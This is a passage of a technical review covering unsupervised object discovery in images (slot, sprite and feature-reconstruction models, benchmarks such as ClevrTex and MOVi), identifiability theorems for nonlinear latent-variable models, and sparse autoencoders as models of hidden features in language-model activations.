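MONet, another model from 2019, picks out regions one after another. *Benchmarking Unsupervised Object Representations for Video Sequences* (2020) describes MONet as having the same generative part as IODINE but a different method of inference. The 14-point gap between the two models on Multi-dSprites therefore recalls Frey and Jojic's comparison, although the models also differed in their settings. Greff and colleagues didn't know why IODINE failed to produce sharp boundaries on those images.

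### Textured objects and explicit sprites

Networks that scored near-perfectly on plain shapes did not score as well on realistic surfaces. When Greff and colleagues trained IODINE on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the model grouped pixels mostly by colour. IODINE also failed to find digits on textured backgrounds.

Karazija, Laina and Rupprecht (2021), in *ClevrTex*, tested this systematically with 50,000 rendered scenes of three to ten objects. They gave the objects and backgrounds 60 materials, such as brick, fabric and forest floor. Their score divides the overlap between a predicted region and the true one by the area the two cover together, and it includes the background:

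| Model | How it represents objects | Plain CLEVR, % | ClevrTex, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPAIR, modified | Contents of boxes | 66 | 0 |
| GNM | Contents of boxes | 60 | 42 |
| MarioNette | Sprites | 57 | 10 |
| DTI-Sprites | Sprites | 49 | 34 |
| IODINE | Slots | 45 | 29 |
| Slot Attention | Slots | 37 | 23 |

Slot Attention scores low on plain CLEVR partly because it tends to spread the background over all its slots, which does not affect the earlier measure. Slot Attention's results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 25 points over three runs.

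GNM separated the textured objects best but had one of the largest reconstruction errors. MONet had by far the smallest error but scored only 20% on separating objects. Karazija and colleagues suggest that a model may find objects more easily if it ignores some detail. A model that reconstructs every detail of a texture has to use its slots for patches of colour, which often cross an object's boundary or cover only part of it. Karazija and colleagues also made scenes in which every object had the same material as the background. No model did well on these scenes, and the models that had partly worked on the earlier ones separated light areas from dark ones.

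MarioNette and DTI-Sprites, both from 2021, brought back explicit sprites. Each learns a dictionary of sprites from unlabelled images by gradient descent, and users can look at the sprites directly. The dictionary limits both methods, because a cube in 60 materials and many orientations needs far more entries than a grey cube. When MarioNette ran out of useful entries, it tiled the image with blobs of colour. DTI-Sprites can transform its sprites, which may explain why it did better than MarioNette and both slot models on ClevrTex. Monnier and colleagues, who developed DTI-Sprites, had also tried it on photographs of horses, but only to separate a horse from its background.

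Deformable Sprites (Ye et al., 2022) avoids the large dictionary by fitting one video at a time. Each element has a single texture image, a mask for every frame, and a deformation that bends the texture to fit the frame. A walking person can therefore keep one sprite while their legs move. But nothing learned from one video carries over to the next, and the method depends on motion, which a still photograph lacks.

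### Reconstructing features instead of pixels

Other researchers gave slots extra information about which pixels belong together. *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes two examples from 2022, SAVi and SAVi++, which apply Slot Attention to video and learn to predict motion and depth. Wang and Adelson had also used motion to group pixels.

*Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* (2022) introduced DINOSAUR, which works on still photographs without motion or depth. It changes what the slots have to reconstruct. A network called DINO, which has already learned from unlabelled ImageNet photographs, converts each image into a grid of features h. Slot Attention groups the features, and a decoder tries to reproduce them. With the simpler of two decoders, slot k outputs a prediction ŷₖ and a mask mₖ, and training minimises

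‖h − Σₖ mₖŷₖ‖².

A zebra's black and white stripes have very different pixel values, but DINO's features tend to be similar across one object. A slot can therefore describe the whole zebra with little information.

The improvement seems to have come from the new target rather than from a better encoder. In the experiments, Slot Attention still produced meaningless stripes when it used DINO's network as its encoder but had to reconstruct pixels. When the target was features, an encoder trained from scratch worked about as well as DINO's.

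On COCO, a set of everyday photographs that often contain dozens of objects, DINOSAUR scored about 41 on the adjusted Rand index. Earlier slot models had failed on such images, so this was a large improvement, but it was still far below the score of 99 on plain shapes. On a related test, DINOSAUR found at least one object correctly in 67% of images, compared with 59% for TokenCut, a leading method at the time. It scored 37% at outlining and labeling objects in another photograph collection, with masks of only 14 × 14 cells, while the best method scored 50%.

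A more powerful decoder roughly halved the reconstruction error on COCO but was worse at telling individual objects apart, because it tended to put several objects of the same kind into one slot. Better reconstruction again came with a less useful set of causes, at least for counting objects. The number of slots also affected whether an object stayed whole or split into parts, and no fixed number suited every image.

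DINOSAUR's slots divide the activations of a trained network by location in the image. This can show which features belong to a zebra, but it doesn't divide the feature vector at one location into separate meanings.

### Is object separation solved?

By 2025, general segmentation models could outline objects in unfamiliar images. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, argued that these models had largely achieved what slot researchers were aiming for. A system can use the outlines to cut out each object and encode it separately, so the number of objects can vary from image to image.

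They compared slot models with two segmentation models, HQES and SAM, on rendered scenes of realistic scanned objects. MOVi-C has 3 to 10 objects per scene, and MOVi-E has 11 to 23. For each true object, the score takes the predicted mask that overlaps it most and measures the overlap as a percentage:

| Model | MOVi-C | MOVi-E |
|---|---|---|
| DINOSAUR | 34.5 | 24.2 |
| SlotDiffusion | 43.6 | 26.4 |
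| DINOSAUR, fine-tuned | 44.2 | 29.9 |
| HQES | 65.4 | 63.8 |
| SAM | 73.5 | 69.7 |

The gap is smaller on the adjusted Rand index, where the fine-tuned DINOSAUR scored 73 on MOVi-C and SAM scored 80. Slot models therefore group pixels fairly well but outline objects poorly.

Rubinstein and colleagues also tested whether cutting out objects helps a classifier ignore misleading backgrounds. On one difficult set of images, a classifier was right 78.5% of the time with masks from HQES and 71.5% with masks from the fine-tuned DINOSAUR. The approach requires choosing the mask that contains the main object, a problem they describe as unsolved. One of their two ways of choosing uses the correct label, so it can test the masks but isn't a practical method.

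These results make a strong case for segmentation models when the goal is good outlines. They don't settle whether a system can discover objects by itself, because HQES and SAM learned from images with masks. An outline also covers only the visible part of an object. IODINE can fill in the hidden part, at least in simple scenes, and sprite models can represent which object is in front. The outline comparison used only rendered scenes, so it doesn't measure the gap on photographs.

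Rubinstein and colleagues found a consistent lack of experimental evidence for two common claims by researchers: that separate object representations let a system learn from less data, and that they let it identify causal mechanisms. This broader criticism applies even if one cares about discovery. The group wants more tests on practical tasks and fewer new ways of producing slots.

Researchers have continued to develop slot models. Tian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ContextFusion and Bootstrap*, argue that existing slot models depend too much on low-level features and lack information about what objects are. They report better results on simulated and real images when they add this information and let the encoder keep learning. *MetaSlot* (2025) and *QASA* (2026) try to remove the fixed number of slots, a limitation that segmentation models don't share. *QASA* still describes Slot Attention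 as a mainstream approach.

### Discovered or supplied

Whether a model has discovered its objects depends on what its designers gave it:

| System | What it needs besides unlabelled images |
|---|---|
| AIR on digits | A maximum number of objects |
| AIR on tables | A 3D renderer and models of the crockery |
| IODINE, Slot Attention | A number of slots |
| MarioNette, DTI-Sprites | A dictionary size |
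| Deformable Sprites | A video with moving objects |
| DINOSAUR | A number of slots, and features learned from ImageNet |
| HQES | 151,000 images with masks |
| SAM | 11 million images with masks |

DINOSAUR is a borderline case. Neither it nor DINO uses labels, but people chose the ImageNet photographs that DINO was trained on, and most of them show a single main object. This may have helped DINO learn something about where objects begin and end. Training on random frames from a security camera might produce less helpful features.

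Recent image-editing systems are supplied with examples of how to divide a picture. Qwen-Image-Layered, which Alibaba's Qwen team released in December 2025, splits a flat picture into several layers with transparency, so that a user can move or recolour one without changing the others. The team trained it on layered pictures, including some extracted from Photoshop documents, in which a designer had already decided what counts as a layer. If designers usually keep a woman and her bag on one layer, the system will probably learn to do the same, even if it has seen many bags without a woman.

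## When interacting causes are uniquely determined, 1999 to 2026

Most of the recovery proofs described so far assume that images are sums of fixed templates, so they don't cover sprite models or slot networks, in which objects move. Since the late 1990s, researchers have studied when a nonlinear model has only one correct set of causes. Independence between the causes is never enough to guarantee this by itself, but restrictions on how the causes interact in the image can be.

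### Two independent descriptions of the same data

In linear independent component analysis, non-Gaussian sources make the solution unique, as Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) explain in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*. But Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (1998), and again in a 1999 journal paper, that there are infinitely many solutions if the mixing can be any nonlinear function.

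Their construction works for any two continuous recordings x₁ and x₂. Keep the second recording as y₁ = x₂, and replace the first with

y₂ = P(X₁ ≤ x₁ | X₂ = x₂),

which is the percentile of x₁ among all cases with the same x₂. Percentiles are uniform between 0 and 1 whatever x₂ is, so y₂ is independent of y₁. Together, y₁ and y₂ also determine both recordings.

Suppose two sources s₁ and s₂ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the recordings are x₁ = s₁ and x₂ = s₁ + s₂. If the sources are 0.3 and 0.5, the recordings are 0.3 and 0.8. When x₂ is 0.8, x₁ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.8. Let y₂ be the fraction of those cases in which x₁ is below its observed value, which here is 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. The pair (x₂, y₂) = (0.8, 0.375) describes the data as well as (s₁, s₂) = (0.3, 0.5), and both pairs consist of independent variables. Yet x₂ is the sum of the two sources,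 and the same method could make any recording count as a cause.

Non-Gaussianity doesn't help, because a nonlinear function can bend any recording until its distribution is Gaussian.

### Training 12,600 models

In the 2010s, many researchers tried to learn *disentangled* representations, in which each learned variable follows one factor of the data, such as an object's position or size. The leading methods were variational autoencoders with a penalty that pushes these variables towards independence across the whole data set. Barlow had proposed a similar goal for sensory codes.

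Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that unsupervised learning can't separate independent causes without further assumptions. Any set of independent causes with a density has infinitely many one-to-one recodings that have exactly the same distribution, but in which every new variable depends on every old one.

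For example, suppose a ball's position and size are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. One can convert each number to a standard Gaussian by matching percentiles, rotate the pair by 45°, and convert the results back. For a ball with position 0.9 and size 0.5, these steps give (1.28, 0), then (0.91, 0.91), and finally the code (0.82, 0.82). Moving the ball to position 0.5 changes the code to (0.5, 0.5), so both numbers change even though the ball's size stays the same. The recoded variables are still independent and uniform, and a decoder that undoes the recoding produces the same images, so no number of images can show which description is right.

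To see how much this matters in practice, Locatello and colleagues tried six methods at six penalty strengths on seven data sets, with 50 random starting points each. Training the 12,600 models took about two and a half years of processor time. The data sets contained simple images, such as white shapes on a black background, and the researchers knew the true factors. The starting point and the penalty strength seemed to matter more than the choice of method. The researchers also found no reliable way to pick the good models without labels, even when they reused settings that had worked on another data set.

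Henniges and colleagues could choose good runs on the bars test without labels, but their model already contained masks and a depth order. An autoencoder with a flexible decoder has much less structure built in, and a representation that mixes position with size can fit the images as well as one that separates them.

Locatello and colleagues also found no evidence that disentangled representations let models learn later tasks from less data. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, adds that different measures of disentanglement don't always agree. The theorem means that researchers have to assume something about the structure of their data, and Locatello and colleagues asked them to state their assumptions. It doesn't rule out success on real data, which may have structure that a model can use.

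### At most one object per pixel

Slot Attention has no prior over its slots, yet it separates simple objects. Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*, looked for an explanation in the *generator*, the function f that turns the slots z₁, …, z_K into an image. Let Iₖ(z) be the pixels that respond to small changes in slot k:

Iₖ(z) = {n : ∂fₙ/∂zₖ ≠ 0}.

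They call a generator *compositional* if Iₖ(z) and Iⱼ(z) share no pixels whenever k and j are different slots. Unlike in Ross and Zemel's model, a pixel can belong to different slots in different images.

This condition doesn't stop one slot from containing two objects, so Brady and colleagues add another, *irreducibility*. For a set S of a slot's pixels, let J(S) be the table of those pixels' derivatives with respect to the slot's variables. Its rank is the number of independent ways in which the variables can change the pixels. However one divides the slot's pixels into two sets S₁ and S₂, the condition requires

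rank J(S₁ ∪ S₂) < rank J(S₁) + rank J(S₂).

Suppose a slot contains two people whose horizontal positions vary independently. Each person has rank 1, and the two together have rank 2, so the condition fails and they count as two objects. If they always walk a fixed distance apart, one number determines both positions. Their combined rank is then 1, which is less than 2, and they count as one object, as they did for Williams and Titsias. A person with movable arms also counts as one object under this definition, because moving the torso also moves the arms. Titsias and Williams's algorithm had divided such a person into three parts.

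The theorem applies when the true generator meets both conditions. Any invertible model whose own decoder is compositional then recovers the true slots, up to their order and an invertible recoding inside each one. The objects don't have to be independent, so the result holds even if coffee cups usually appear with tables.

The proof works by counting the numbers needed to describe the objects. Suppose there are two objects, each described by two numbers, and the model has two slots with two numbers each. If the model puts half of object B in one slot and half in the other, each slot needs its own copy of whatever the halves share. By irreducibility, the two halves then take at least three numbers. Object A takes at least two, so the total is at least five, but the model has only four. To manage with four, it would have to let some pixels depend on both slots, which the compositional decoder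 doesn't allow.

The argument depends on the model having exactly as many numbers as the true scene. Slot models in practice usually have more.

Brady and colleagues tested the theorem with 180 models on artificial vectors of 40 to 100 numbers, made from two, three or five slots. The training cost included a penalty on pixels that respond to two slots:

C = Σₙ Σ_{k<j} ‖∂fₙ/∂zₖ‖ ‖∂fₙ/∂zⱼ‖.

Models with both low reconstruction error and low C recovered the slots. The researchers then trained MONet, Slot Attention and an additive autoencoder on images of two to four simple shapes and measured both quantities. Recovery again tended to be better when both were low, but the 16-number slots also contained some information about other objects. Training directly on C is too slow for large images because it requires differentiating derivatives.

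### Images as sums of slots

Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, allow several slots to affect one pixel, as long as their contributions add:

f(z) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + … + f_K(z_K).

This is much more general than a sum of fixed templates, because each slot's picture can depend on its variables in a complicated way. An equivalent condition is that ∂²f/∂zᵢ∂zⱼ = 0 whenever variables i and j belong to different slots, so moving one object doesn't change the effect of moving another.

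The idea of the proof is easiest to follow with two slots of one variable each. Suppose a learned decoder with codes p and q reproduces every image, and write the true causes v₁ and v₂ as functions of p and q. Differentiating the image with respect to p and then q gives zero for the learned decoder, because it is a sum. The true decoder has to give the same result:

0 = Σᵢ [fᵢ″(vᵢ) (∂vᵢ/∂p)(∂vᵢ/∂q) + fᵢ′(vᵢ) ∂²vᵢ/∂p∂q].

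Here f₁′, f₁″, f₂′ and f₂″ are whole images, with one number per pixel. If they are linearly independent, a weighted sum of them is zero only if every coefficient is zero. Therefore (∂vᵢ/∂p)(∂vᵢ/∂q) = 0, so each true cause depends on only one of the learned codes at any point.

Lachapelle and colleagues call this independence requirement *sufficient nonlinearity*. A linear decoder fails it because its second derivatives are all zero, and the rotation problem returns. Two balls with two coordinates each give ten derivative images, and a 64 × 64 colour image has 12,288 values, which is more than enough dimensions for them to be independent.

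The theorem also requires that one can move gradually from any training scene to any other without leaving the training distribution, which prevents the slots from swapping roles between scenes. Recovery got worse when the researchers broke this condition. Even when the condition holds, one can add a fixed picture to one slot and subtract it from another, as with Ghahramani's horizontal and vertical lines.

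Additivity also determines images missing from the training set. Suppose the training images show two balls at various heights, but never both in the upper half. The model has still learned what each ball looks like up high, so adding the two pictures gives the missing scene correctly. In general, the result covers every combination of slot values in which each value appears somewhere in training. *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (2023) similarly extends the one-slot-per-pixel condition to unseen combinations.

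Some of these combinations make no physical sense. If the training set contains balls at positions (1, 2) and (2, 1), the model can also generate (1, 1), with both balls in the same place.

Lachapelle and colleagues compared an additive decoder with an ordinary one on images of two balls, with ten runs each. The score measures how well the learned slots predict the true positions, and 100 is perfect:

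| Images | Ordinary decoder | Additive decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Heights vary, never both high | 70.6 | 91.5 |
| The missing scenes, with both high | 73.7 | 89.5 |
| Balls move freely and independently | 53.9 | 92.2 |
| Second ball's position depends on the first's | 78.1 | 99.9 |

Both decoders reconstructed the training images with very small errors, so reconstruction error was of little use for detecting that the ordinary decoder had mixed up the balls. But the test suited additivity perfectly, because neither ball ever hid part of the other. The balls in the first two rows move in separate columns, and for the other rows the researchers discarded every image with such an overlap.

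### Weaker interactions between objects than within them

Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2024), in *Interaction Asymmetry*, unified these two results and allowed some interaction between slots. Their principle is that parts of one concept interact in more complex ways than parts of different concepts. For example, moving the front half of a car also moves the back half, but doesn't change the street.

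They measure complexity by the order of the cross-derivatives. For variables i and j in different slots, the conditions are:

| Order n | Condition between slots | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (∂f/∂zᵢ)(∂f/∂zⱼ) = 0 at every pixel | One slot per pixel |
| 1 | ∂²f/∂zᵢ∂zⱼ = 0 | Sums of slots |
| 2 | All third derivatives that involve both i and j are zero | Sums, plus products such as zᵢzⱼ |

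The interaction within a slot has to be stronger. For every way of splitting the slot's variables into two groups, there must be an interaction of order n + 1 between the groups.

The proof is by contradiction. If a model spreads one true slot over two learned slots, two parts with an interaction of order n + 1 end up in different slots. The model allows interactions only up to order n between slots, so it can't reproduce the images.

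A change of coordinates could make the interaction disappear, however. Suppose a slot has variables p and q, and affects one pixel, whose value is pq. This looks like an interaction, but

pq = (p + q)²/4 − (p − q)²/4,

so a model could put p + q in one slot and p − q in another and simply add their contributions. Brady and colleagues therefore require the interaction to survive every linear change of coordinates within the slot. A second pixel with the value p² would be enough here, because no single change of coordinates removes the interaction from both pixels. They also need a linear independence condition like the one for additive decoders.

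They prove the result for n up to 2 and conjecture that it holds for larger n. Limited interaction also lets the model predict unseen combinations. The slots can affect one another only through polynomials of fixed degree, and a polynomial's values in a small region determine it everywhere. They aren't sure that the principle applies to single attributes such as an object's horizontal position, which may have no complex internal structure.

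The experiment used a network whose decoder computes each pixel from a weighted mixture of slots. The penalty for pixel l is the sum of AₗⱼAₗₖ over all pairs of slots, where Aₗₖ is the pixel's weight on slot k. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give a penalty of 0.25, and weights of 1 and 0 give a penalty of 0. A separate penalty limits how much information the slots contain.

They scored the models on Sprites, which contains flat shapes that rarely overlap, and on CLEVR6, where objects cast shadows and reflect one another. "Grouping" is the adjusted Rand index after assigning each pixel to the slot that affects it most. "Separation" is that slot's average share of the total effect on a pixel, in per cent:

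| Model | Sprites, grouping | Sprites, separation | CLEVR6, grouping | CLEVR6, separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 80.5 | 57.0 | 92.7 | 54.8 |
| Interaction penalty only | 82.8 | 73.8 | 79.2 | 51.6 |
| Information penalty only | 92.6 | 92.8 | 96.6 | 80.3 |
| Both penalties | 93.6 | 95.0 | 96.5 | 83.8 |
| Slot Attention, separate decoding | 89.2 | 91.4 | 97.0 | 95.3 |

Limiting information produced most of the improvement. Adding the interaction penalty helped a little more, but using that penalty alone made grouping on CLEVR6 worse. Brady and colleagues found that the information penalty can reduce interaction as a side effect, which may explain this. Slot Attention kept the slots almost completely separate on CLEVR6, but unlike Brady and colleagues' decoder, its decoder couldn't reproduce reflections.

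The experiment tests the new theorem only indirectly. The penalty favours one slot per pixel, which is the case n = 0, and its connection to higher orders is a conjecture. The experiment did not include a test on unseen combinations.

### Occlusion breaks all three conditions

Lachapelle and colleagues explain in words why an additive decoder can't represent occlusion: if object B moves in front of object A, A's variables stay the same but some of its pixels disappear. A short calculation, which is not from any of these papers, extends the point to the other conditions. Let u be the position of a front object with brightness a, and let v be the position of the object behind it. A pixel has the value

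x = m(u)a + (1 − m(u))b(v),

where m(u) is the front object's mask at that pixel and b(v) is the brightness behind it. The derivatives are

- ∂x/∂u = m′(u)(a − b(v)),
- ∂x/∂v = (1 − m(u))b′(v),
- ∂²x/∂u∂v = −m′(u)b′(v).

Where the front object fully covers the pixel or misses it, m′(u) is zero and so is the cross-derivative. At a moving edge, where m′(u) is not zero, the additive condition fails if the brightness behind the edge changes with v. The condition of one slot per pixel also fails there, unless a equals b(v) or the pixel is already fully covered. A perfectly sharp edge doesn't avoid the problem, because the image then jumps as the object moves and has no derivative at the jump.

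As the object moves, its edge passes over many pixels, so additivity fails across more than a thin border. At each of those pixels, the front object's effect depends on what is behind it, just as the tree trunk needed different additive templates in front of a wall and in front of a hedge.

Allowing products doesn't solve this either. For n = 2, the third derivative −m″(u)b′(v) would have to be zero, so m could only be a straight line in u. For any larger n, m would have to be a polynomial. A mask can't be a polynomial, because it is 0 while the object is far from the pixel and 1 while the object covers it, and a polynomial that is constant over an interval is constant everywhere. Proving the conjecture for higher orders would therefore not cover ordinary occlusion.

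Shadows and transparency are sometimes easier. If a fixed pane of glass contributes half of a pixel's brightness and the wall behind it contributes the other half, the result is a sum, which the additive theorem allows. If a lamp's strength multiplies a wall's brightness, the result is a product, which n = 2 allows. If the whole image is such a product, taking logarithms makes it additive, as Lachapelle and colleagues point out. But moving shadows and moving panes have edges, so the same calculation applies to them.

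In 2023, Brady and colleagues listed translucency, reflections and the borders of occluding objects as violations of their assumptions. In 2024, Brady and colleagues wrote that additive generators can model only trivial interactions, such as objects that don't occlude one another. Lachapelle and colleagues note that slot models usually combine objects with masks that sum to 1, which lets one object remove another's pixels. Their theorem therefore doesn't cover the decoders people actually use, although it may help explain why similar ones work.

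### More data instead of a simpler generator

Other theorems leave the generator almost unrestricted and require more information about the causes. Brady and colleagues list several kinds:

| Extra information | What the researcher needs |
|---|---|
| Time | Sequences in which the causes have suitable patterns over time |
| An auxiliary variable | A label for each image, with causes that are independent once the label is known |
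| Interventions | Images from before and after something changes particular causes |
| Several views | Groups of images that share some or all of their causes |

In *Publications*, an annotated list of his papers, Hyvärinen describes a 2016 method that uses time. He and Morioka proved that it recovers the independent components, which earlier approaches to the nonlinear problem could not do.

To see how a label can help, suppose the two sources from the start of this section are recorded in a second session, in which s₁ never exceeds 0.5. The sources are still independent. But under the first session's percentile formula, y₂ can take any value from 0 to 1 when the sum is 0.4, and can't exceed 0.375 when the sum is 1.2. The two variables in the alternative description are now dependent, so the second session rules that description out.

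One general theorem of this kind requires at least 2d + 1 labels for d causes, so ten causes need at least 21. The causes' distributions must also differ enough between labels, and the labels must affect every cause. Time-of-day labels from a security camera might satisfy this last condition for the lighting but not for a parked car.

Extra information about the causes doesn't determine what unseen combinations of them look like. If the generator can be any smooth function, it can produce anything outside the scenes in the training set. Brady and colleagues therefore argue that predicting new combinations always requires some restriction on the generator.

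Complete occlusion is a problem for both approaches because they usually assume that the generator is invertible. If a cup is entirely behind a book, moving it slightly doesn't change the image, so no method can work out its position from that image alone. A video can help if the cup is visible in other frames and its motion is predictable, which is how sprite models learn the hidden parts of a background. A proof for this case would have to treat the whole clip as the observation and assume that each object is visible often enough to determine its position while it is hidden.

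## Sparse autoencoders as models of hidden causes, 2022 to 2026

The theorems in the previous section had to allow for complicated generators, because a moving object changes an image in complicated ways. Researchers who study language model activations usually assume a much simpler generator, in which each activation vector is a sum of a few fixed directions, as Olshausen and Field did with patches of photographs.

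### More features than dimensions

Each layer of a language model turns every *token* (a word or part of a word) into a vector of M numbers. Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022 that such a vector can represent more than M features, where a *feature* is an interpretable property of the text, such as being about tennis. According to this *superposition* hypothesis, the vector is

y = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + x_N w_N,

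where wᵢ is the direction for feature i, xᵢ is the feature's strength, and N is larger than M. Most of the strengths are zero for any given token.

Only M directions can be exactly perpendicular in M dimensions, but exponentially many can be nearly perpendicular, as O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt explain in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). Features whose directions are not exactly perpendicular interfere with each other. For example, three directions of length 1 in a plane, 120° apart, have pairwise inner products of −0.5. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the inner products of the representation y with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting negative values to zero recovers the feature exactly. If the first two features are both active with strength 1, the inner products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and the same step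 identifies the right features but halves their strengths.

The number of dimensions needed to recover a set of features depends on the recovery method. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) considers a million features, of which 100 are active at once. Ignoring constant factors, a nonlinear method needs about 920 dimensions, while a linear one needs about 20,000. A typical language model's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so they could contain features that no linear method can recover reliably.

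### The autoencoder as a factorial model

A sparse autoencoder consists of an encoder and a decoder:

z = ReLU(W_e y + b_e) and ŷ = Dz + b_d.

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The code z has one activity for each column of D, and there are often tens of thousands of columns. Training adjusts both parts to minimise the average of

‖y − ŷ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

over many activation vectors, with the columns of D fixed at length 1. This is the cost that sparse coding uses, so each part has a role in a factorial model:

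| Part of the autoencoder | Role in the factorial model |
|---|---|
| Decoder D | Dictionary, with a sum as the combination rule |
| Squared error | Gaussian noise |
| Penalty λ Σ zᵢ | Prior under which activities are independent and usually near zero |
| Encoder | Amortised inference of the single most probable code |

Newer versions differ mostly in how they enforce sparsity. A TopK autoencoder has no sparsity penalty and keeps only the k largest activities for each token. A JumpReLU autoencoder sets activities below a learned threshold to zero.

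The prior also treats the codes of different tokens, or different patches of an image, as independent. In *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) point out that shuffling an image's patches leaves the training loss unchanged. They found that features from a vision network often had holes inside the object they should cover, and that neighbouring patches of one region could activate different features. Titsias and Williams had blamed a similar assumption about neighbouring pixels for the noisy masks in their van example.

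Mencattini and colleagues split each patch's code into a smooth part s and a local part r, and added a penalty proportional to

Σ wᵢⱼ ‖sᵢ − sⱼ‖²,

where the sum runs over neighbouring patches and wᵢⱼ sets the strength of each link. If a feature has smooth activities of 1, 0 and 1 in three patches in a row, the squared differences add up to 2. Filling the hole reduces them to 0. The local part has the opposite preference, so it can represent edges and small objects.

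On synthetic data with known dictionaries, the new method recovered the concepts better in 288 of 300 settings, but the data came from the same smooth-plus-local model that the method assumes. On activations from DINOv2, a vision network, the method made features follow objects more closely for all four kinds of autoencoder tested, but it reconstructed fine detail less accurately.

### Rain, a sprinkler and one linear layer

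The encoder computes every activity in one pass, so it has the same difficulty with explaining away as Saund's one-pass rules. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a lawn that could be wet from rain, which also wets the roof, or from a sprinkler.

To put numbers on the example, suppose rain adds 1 to the readings for both the lawn and the roof, while the sprinkler adds 1 to the lawn only. The two directions, (1, 1) and (1, 0), overlap. Each cause is present with probability 0.1, and the readings have Gaussian noise with variance 0.1. Bayes' rule then gives the following probabilities:

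| Lawn | Roof | Probability that the sprinkler was on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 94% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 49% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.7% |

An encoder unit for the sprinkler computes one weighted sum of the two readings and applies a fixed function to it. If the roof has no weight in that sum, the unit gives the same output for all three rows. If the roof has some weight, the output changes with the roof reading even when that reading is low enough to rule out rain and the correct probability depends only on the lawn. (Noise can push a reading below zero.) Two pairs of readings can then have the same weighted sum but different correct probabilities, so no choice of weights or function gives the correct probability in every case.

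Vafaii and colleagues prove this for any feature whose direction is neither perpendicular nor parallel to that of at least one other feature, assuming on/off causes and Gaussian noise. The result covers ReLU and JumpReLU encoders but not TopK encoders, where a feature's activity also depends on whether other features are more active.

O'Neill and colleagues had earlier proved a related limit on recovering the strengths of features. Suppose a ReLU encoder is correct whenever a single feature is active. Feature 2's input to unit 1 must then be zero or negative. When features 1 and 2 are both active, their inputs to unit 1 add up, so the unit's output matches the strength of feature 1 only if feature 2 contributes exactly zero. The same holds for every pair, so the encoder would need N independent outputs from a vector with only M dimensions, which is impossible if N is larger than M. In the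 example with three directions, the unwanted contribution was −0.5.

This theorem is about recovering every possible sparse code exactly. It does not rule out a one-pass encoder that is nearly right on most inputs, and an encoder with several layers could do better.

### How much the single pass costs

The *amortisation gap* is the loss in accuracy from using a trained encoder instead of searching for the best code for each input. O'Neill and colleagues measured it on synthetic data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, three of them active at a time. Their score was the average correlation between learned and true features. When the methods had to learn both the codes and the dictionary, sparse coding with an iterative search scored more than 10% higher than the autoencoder on the codes and learned a dictionary about 10% closer to the true one. An encoder with a hidden layer did about as well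 as sparse coding on the dictionary but only slightly better than the autoencoder on the codes.

O'Neill and colleagues then trained all three methods on activations from GPT-2, a small language model. They used another language model, GPT-4o, to explain 500 features from each method, and a second copy to predict from each explanation which new examples would activate the feature. The median score for these predictions was 0.83 for the encoder with a hidden layer, and about 0.6 for both the ordinary autoencoder and the iterative search. The more powerful encoder helped, but the iterative search didn't, perhaps because they hadn't tuned it for data on this scale.

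Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested whether the errors came from the encoder or the dictionary. They generated data from known causes and withheld some combinations of causes from training. After training an autoencoder, they froze its dictionary and replaced the encoder with an iterative search. This barely improved recovery, because many of the learned directions were wrong. When they gave the same search the true dictionary, the causes it recovered had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the true causes for every problem size they tried, from 50 to 10,000 causes.

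Iterative inference was more useful during training. With 100 causes, ten of them active, and 47 dimensions, the correlation for a dictionary learner that searched for each code rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 once it had 1,000 training examples. The autoencoders didn't catch up when given more data. This resembles Frey and Jojic's comparison, where bad inference early in training led mean field to learn masks for the wrong arrangement of layers. But with 10,000 causes, the iterative learner's score also fell to about 0.3, so better inference wasn't enough to learn a large dictionary.

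For activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B, Barin-Pacela and colleagues could only test whether the codes were useful for classifying text. Over eight tasks, the iterative learner's codes averaged 95.8% accuracy and a TopK autoencoder's averaged 94.6%. A classifier using the raw activations reached 95.6%, so these tasks provide little evidence about whether either method found the right causes.

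### Encoders that explain away

*Matching-pursuit autoencoders* replace the single pass with a sequence. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the procedure:

1. Start with a residual equal to the activation vector.
2. Pick the direction that best matches the residual.
3. Add that direction's contribution to the reconstruction and subtract it from the residual.
4. Repeat with what remains.

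Choosing one cause at a time is riskier when causes add together than it was for the opaque objects of Williams and Titsias. Suppose the dictionary contains the features (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), with true strengths 1 and 0.5, so the activation vector is (1.3, 0.4). The first step picks (1, 0) with strength 1.3, which is too high because it includes part of the second feature. The residual is (0, 0.4), which gives the second feature a strength of only 0.32. Later steps can correct the first estimate only by selecting the first feature again with a negative strength.

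*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) reports that these autoencoders recovered hierarchically organised features that standard ones missed. This makes sense if features at different levels are nearly perpendicular, since subtracting one leaves the next almost unchanged. According to the paper, the method relies on an assumption of this kind, and its greedy choices can fail when there is a lot of noise.

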